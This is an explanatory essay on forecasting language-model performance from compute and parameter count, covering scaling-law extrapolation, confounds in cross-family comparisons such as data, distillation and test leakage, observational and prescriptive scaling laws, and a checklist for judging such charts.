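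### From compute to real ability

People who forecast AI progress often link several such predictions. They estimate how much compute developers will have, convert it into a loss, convert the loss into benchmark scores, and infer from the scores what the models will be able to do. Each conversion has its own errors.

Misjudging future compute has little effect on the loss forecast. If a developer plans a run with 100 times the compute of the largest Delphi model but gets a third of that, the refitted law predicts a loss only 0.02 higher. The effect on dates is larger, because if compute grows fourfold a year, the developer would reach the planned compute almost ten months late.

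To predict loss from compute, the forecaster relies on the fitted floor and exponent and assumes that the recipe stays the same. Marin's record supports extrapolating by a factor of about 300 under these conditions. A forecast several years ahead may require extrapolating by a factor of many thousands, and the recipe will have changed by then.

A small error in predicted loss can become a larger error in predicted benchmark score, and the OLMo ladder's score forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Scores also stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly.

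The last link, from scores to real ability, has no fitted law comparable to the others, partly because real work consists of many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. That half-point gain would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps, yet it would make the model far more useful. These figures assume the model cannot correct itself, and a model that notices and repairs its mistakes would follow a different curve.

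### What a ladder of base models leaves out

A forecast of pretraining loss describes only the base model, which has learned only to predict text. It leaves out the effects of post-training, which includes practice on example answers and reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and is trained to repeat behavior that earns a reward. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the post-trained Snowball reaches about the quality of GPT-OSS, an openly released OpenAI model. Even a correct forecast of Snowball's pretraining loss could not have shown this.

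A ladder that plots loss against parameter count also leaves out reasoning time. Many current models do better if they can generate more text before answering. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of compute per task used in their training from models that keep improving beyond it. For the second kind, a benchmark score measures performance at one compute limit, and a user who pays for more compute can get abilities that the test didn't show.

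Changing the training recipe can also make a forecast wrong. According to Hall, Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe needs 6.7 times less compute than Delphi's dense recipe in theory, and 3.6 times less on the hardware the team used. In the worked case, a 6.7-fold saving lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, roughly 15 times Delphi's forecasting error. Extending the Delphi curve to Marin's next model would therefore have predicted too high a loss, although the curve was excellent for its own recipe.

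Some improvements are hard to see on a small ladder. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with compute. Its example, with invented numbers, is a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If this factor grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, it would be 0.66 at 10¹⁸, so the smallest runs would need more compute with the method than without it. At 10²⁰ operations, the gain would be about 0.01 nats under the refitted law, which is within the range of noise from random seeds. A developer who tested the method only at that scale could easily reject it. Running both recipes at several sizes gives a better chance of noticing that the new one improves relative to the old as compute grows, if the noise is small enough and the largest runs are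 large enough.

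## Comparing released models trained on different data and compute

Most people who ask how performance changes with size plot the benchmark scores of released models against parameter count and draw a line through the points, instead of training a ladder. The slope of that line combines the effect of size with the effects of everything else that changes with size.

Suppose that a score depends on both size and data:

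S = s + b × log N + c × log D.

Suppose also that, among the plotted models, log D rises on average by m for each unit of log N. A line fitted to S against log N alone then has the slope

b + c × m.

Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. If every model was trained on the same number of tokens, m is 0 and the slope is b, while the same number of tokens per parameter makes m equal to 1. If the small models are newer and were trained on more data than the large ones, m is negative, and the line can be nearly flat even though size helps. Every other difference that varies with size adds a term of the same kind.

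### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three dense models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens. For the other two, the table assumes one pass over the whole corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. The losses come from the joint loss law with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants. They only illustrate the arithmetic, because the constants were fitted to different text and to runs with far fewer tokens per parameter than the 8-billion model's 1,875.

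| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Loss by the formula | Loss if every size had 39 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 | 2.121 |
| 70 billion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.930 | 1.958 |
| 405 billion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.893 | 1.893 |

All three models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio falls almost fiftyfold from the smallest to the largest. A curve through them therefore shows how much size helps when the amount of data is nearly fixed. The predicted loss falls by 0.13 from the smallest model to the largest, but it would fall by 0.23 if all three had the largest model's ratio. Treating the family as a fixed-ratio ladder would therefore underestimate the gain from scaling by more than 40 percent.

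Meta deliberately overtrained the smaller models to make them as good as possible for the compute needed to run them. Under the refitted law, a model of about 80 billion parameters would have made the best use of the compute that trained the 8-billion-parameter model.

The benchmark scores also rise more slowly as the models get larger. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the post-trained models score 48.3, 66.4 and 73.3 percent. That is 19 points per tenfold increase in size for the first step and 9 for the second. This doesn't show that size has stopped helping. The size penalty shrinks as models grow, so the predicted loss also falls only half as fast in the second step.

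Adding the previous generation makes the chart worse. According to Meta, the Llama 2 corpus had 1.8 trillion tokens. The joint loss law predicts a different improvement for each pair of models when the parameter count rises from 7 or 8 billion to 70 billion.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Tokens, larger relative to smaller | Predicted drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | 1 | 0.092 |
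| Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1 | 0.100 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | 8.3 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.12 | 0.055 |

The two same-generation pairs give nearly the same value, while the values from the mixed pairs differ by a factor of 2.5. Plotting compute instead of size doesn't solve the problem. The smallest Llama 3 model and the largest Llama 2 model used almost the same compute (7.2 and 7.6 × 10²³ operations), so they would be at nearly the same point on that axis, even though the Llama 2 model has nearly nine times as many parameters.

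These figures account only for the number of tokens. Meta also changed the tokenizer, which raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the 8.3-fold increase in tokens between the generations represents about a 10-fold increase in English text. Meta credits better and more varied data, along with scale, for most of the improvement.

### The training text

Data quality is harder to adjust for than data quantity because developers rarely disclose their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe.

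The best evidence on how much the text matters comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on benchmark answers against its loss on general text, then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the points moved to a new curve. The curves have the form

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task,

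where K, κ and the two floors are constants to fit. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings left the points on the same curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved them slightly. Changing the training text moved them a lot.

The next table gives some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Mamba is an architecture without the attention layers of a transformer such as Llama. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

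| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
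| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU answers are 2.24 for FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 for C4. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag, so no single adjustment for "data quality" would make the two models comparable on both benchmarks. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but not on the benchmarks.

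Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with similar loss will do similarly well on benchmarks if they were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on this regularity in their small-scale experiments. The match is only approximate. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had identical losses on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but their losses on ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on correct answers, not accuracy, and the models they trained were small.

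In some later results, models with equal training loss performed differently on benchmarks. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts without changing the number used per token, training loss kept falling, and so did error on TriviaQA (a quiz of factual questions) and HellaSwag. Results on GSM8K's mathematics problems improved up to a point and then got worse. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token reasoned better, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the difference. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a tight relation between loss and benchmark error at every level of sparsity on several groups of tasks, so the mismatch may be specific to multi-step reasoning.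 Either way, equal loss is weaker evidence of equal ability when comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model.

### Shape, tokenizer and distillation in current families

Newer families resemble ladders, but their models differ in more than size. Qwen3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) notes that they share a tokenizer and vocabulary. Their shape varies irregularly, however. The dimensions in that paper give a feed-forward ratio of 3.0 at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.8 at 4 billion and 3.4 at 14 billion. For a larger pair of dense models, the paper had to use the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models of the previous generation, Qwen2.5, which has a different tokenizer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has the same width as the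 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but a feed-forward ratio of 5.4. A chart of Qwen models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters would therefore combine models built with different recipes.

Distillation causes a more serious distortion. A small model (the student) learns from both the text and the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) assigns to all possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer.

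Apertus, a family with open data from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a well-documented case. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three base models added to the family by distilling a larger one, using less than 20 percent of the compute spent on training the teacher. Plotting these students by their own training compute leaves out at least five sixths of the total compute behind them. Plotting them by parameter count can also mislead. If distillation works, each student has a lower loss than an ordinary model of its size, so a line from the students to the teacher is too flat. In the Llama 3 example, lowering the smallest model's loss by 0.03 would cut the apparent gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters by a third.

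Llama has the same problem at the small end. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), Meta used the outputs of its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models to pretrain the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Adding that model to the three above would extend the range of sizes but also change the training method at the small end of the curve.

No simple formula corrects for the teacher's effect on a student model's performance. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained students on up to 300 billion tokens and found that even teachers weaker than the student could help, and that larger teachers weren't always better. At 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion.

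### Post-training and leaked questions

Published scores usually come from post-trained models, and post-training can differ between sizes. Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so the 8-billion-parameter model's scores partly depend on the 405-billion-parameter model they are compared with.

The effect of post-training also depends on the test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar compute. The base models were close behind on MMLU-Pro but far below on hard mathematics problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A chart that mixes base and post-trained models will therefore distort mathematics scores much more than knowledge scores.

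A model with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in weight decay. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. Versions of a model with the same name can also have different scores. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's coding and cyber defense scores without changing its size.

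Test questions that leak into the training data raise scores without a matching gain in ability. Like leaked held-out text, they can make the size curve too steep, but training on similar questions can make it too flat. When Meta added the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the last phase of pretraining, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 and 6.4 percent respectively on held-out questions, while its largest model hardly changed. Meta left such training sets out of that phase for its released models, but other developers may include them.

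Extreme cases are easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues mention a model named Benchmaxx, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, that scored 48 percent on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8 percent. They didn't investigate why. Moderate leaks are much harder to detect. To look for one, Zhang and colleagues used scores on an older test to predict scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, then checked whether models released after the competition beat their predictions. Among 90 models, the later ones did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). In a separate reproduction from the released data, also titled *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, the shift was large enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 64 percent, so the test is too imprecise to rule out a substantial leak.

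### Models of unknown size

Many of the strongest models can't be plotted by size because their developers don't publish parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the missing counts from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store a fact like the founding year of a minor museum, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts and fitted a line between accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

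The line explains 91 percent of the variation in accuracy, but the 90 percent interval for an individual estimate extends about a factor of three in both directions. If two closed models really differ tenfold in size and the errors in their estimates are independent, the estimated ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 47, which makes a slope between them almost meaningless. Models that refuse many questions also look smaller than they are. A chart that uses these estimates can't show that knowledge grows with size, because the method assumes it.

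For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Results from Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning may depend more on the active count, so which count to plot on the horizontal axis depends on the test.

### Observational scaling laws

Some researchers have tried to use released models in spite of these differences. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that all models draw on a few common abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Their procedure has four steps:

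1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. They used eight benchmarks and 77 base models from 21 families.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80 percent, and three captured about 97 percent. These sums are the capability scores.
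3. Within each family, fit a straight line between each capability score and the logarithm of training compute. The line's slope and height describe the family's efficiency.
4. For a new task, fit one S-shaped curve, shared by all families, that turns the capability scores into accuracy.

The family lines can express any model's ability as the compute that a reference family would need to match it. With compute C measured in units of 10²¹ operations, the line for the main capability score is 0.52 × log C − 0.92 for Llama 2, 0.43 × log C − 0.52 for Qwen1.5 and 0.13 × log C − 0.41 for OPT. At 10²³ operations, log C is 2, so a Qwen1.5 model scores 0.34 and an OPT model scores −0.15. According to the Llama 2 line, a Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to match the Qwen1.5 model and 3 × 10²² to match the OPT model. The Llama 2 equivalent is therefore nearly nine times as large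 for Qwen1.5 as for OPT, although both models used the same compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the accuracy of stronger ones on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table compares the method's typical error, in percentage points, with that of a curve based on training compute alone.

| Task | Training compute | Capability scores |
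|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence about how performance depends on size. To predict a model's accuracy on a new task, the method needs that model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. Predicting ability from compute requires a line fitted to models from the same family, usually three to five of them. Most of these lines fit closely, but this is weak evidence because a line through so few points often fits closely.

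The method also assumes that one line describes a family from its smallest member to its largest. Distilling only the small members would break that assumption. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for differences within families or leaked test questions.

Model families still differ in how they scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the error of a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. Over a tenfold increase in size, the error falls by about 60 percent in Qwen3.5 and 21 percent in Ministral 3. A slope measured in one family can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the test and the classifier are the same.

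### Prescriptive scaling

Zhang and colleagues ask a different question: given a compute budget, what score can a developer reach with current methods? They therefore fit a curve near the top of the cloud of points instead of through the middle. For each benchmark, the curve is

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × z),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. They choose the constants so that about 98 percent of models at any level of compute fall below the curve. To do this, they minimize an error measure in which a point above the curve counts 49 times as much as a point equally far below it. They don't use the highest score at each level, because it depends on how many models people happened to train there and on outliers such as Benchmaxx.

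Zhang and colleagues divided several thousand open-weight models by date into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Too many new models were above the curve on hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The calibration error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Including compute therefore improved the forecasts, but forecasts that ignored it were not far off over these short intervals.

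At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hard mathematics problems. These are the scores people achieved with the models and methods available at the time. They depend on the compute estimates being right and on the models in the collection representing what developers can do. If the collection is missing a better recipe, the true limit is higher. The curve also can't show the effect of changing only model size, since the best models at low and high compute may come from different families.

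Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with parameter count in place of compute, and added release date in a further version. Release date made a large difference in mathematics, where the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such plots of leaderboard scores as a controlled scaling law for parameters.

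Results on Li's factual questions were the opposite of those on mathematics. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models answered questions about obscure facts no more accurately than older models of the same size, within measurement error. A correction for release date therefore has to be estimated separately for each test.

### How to judge a chart that mixes families

A common statistical correction gives every family its own constant:

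score = constant for the family + b × log N + c × release date.

The constant absorbs any advantage that a family has at every size, such as better data, so b reflects comparisons within families. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also lets the slope vary by family, and found that adding the release date didn't improve the fit. The correction can change a result considerably. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models made worse forecasts on certain problems, with a correlation of −0.51 over 28 models. Removing differences between developers changed the correlation to −0.76. The trend kept the same direction when the paper included only one model per release line, which left 16, and when it dropped each developer in turn.

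Fitting a separate constant for each model family can't remove a difference that changes with size within a family. In Llama 3, the tokens-per-parameter ratio falls proportionally as the parameter count rises, so no regression on those three models can separate their effects. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about four published trajectories from three families, in which scale, recipe, checkpoints and evaluation all varied together.

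Someone who has to judge such a chart can work through it as follows:

1. Check what each point is. Separate base models from post-trained ones, note whether the count is total or active parameters, and remove models of unknown size or show them with their full error range.
2. Write down the tokens and compute for each model and calculate the tokens-per-parameter ratio. If it changes steadily with size, the slope describes that combination and not size alone.
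3. Connect only models of one generation. If the slopes within generations differ from the slope of the whole chart, the overall line mostly reflects differences between recipes.
4. Mark the models that learned from a larger one, and see whether the slope changes without them.
5. Run every model on the same questions with the same prompts, and include some questions written after the newest model's training data ends. For loss, use bits per byte on the same text.
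6. Add family constants and release dates, count related models as one group, and drop each developer in turn.

Steps 1 and 5 can correct differences in measurement almost completely. Step 6 can correct for advantages that a family has at every size, if the comparison includes several families with several sizes each. Differences in token count can be corrected only if some models of similar size and recipe were trained on different amounts of data. Nobody can correct for an undisclosed data mixture, or work out what a distilled model would have scored without its teacher.

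A cross-family chart can still show, for example, which available model is best at a given size or how quickly small models are improving. To measure how much of a gain comes from parameter count, a researcher has to train every size with the same recipe or use a suite, such as Pythia, that was trained that way.
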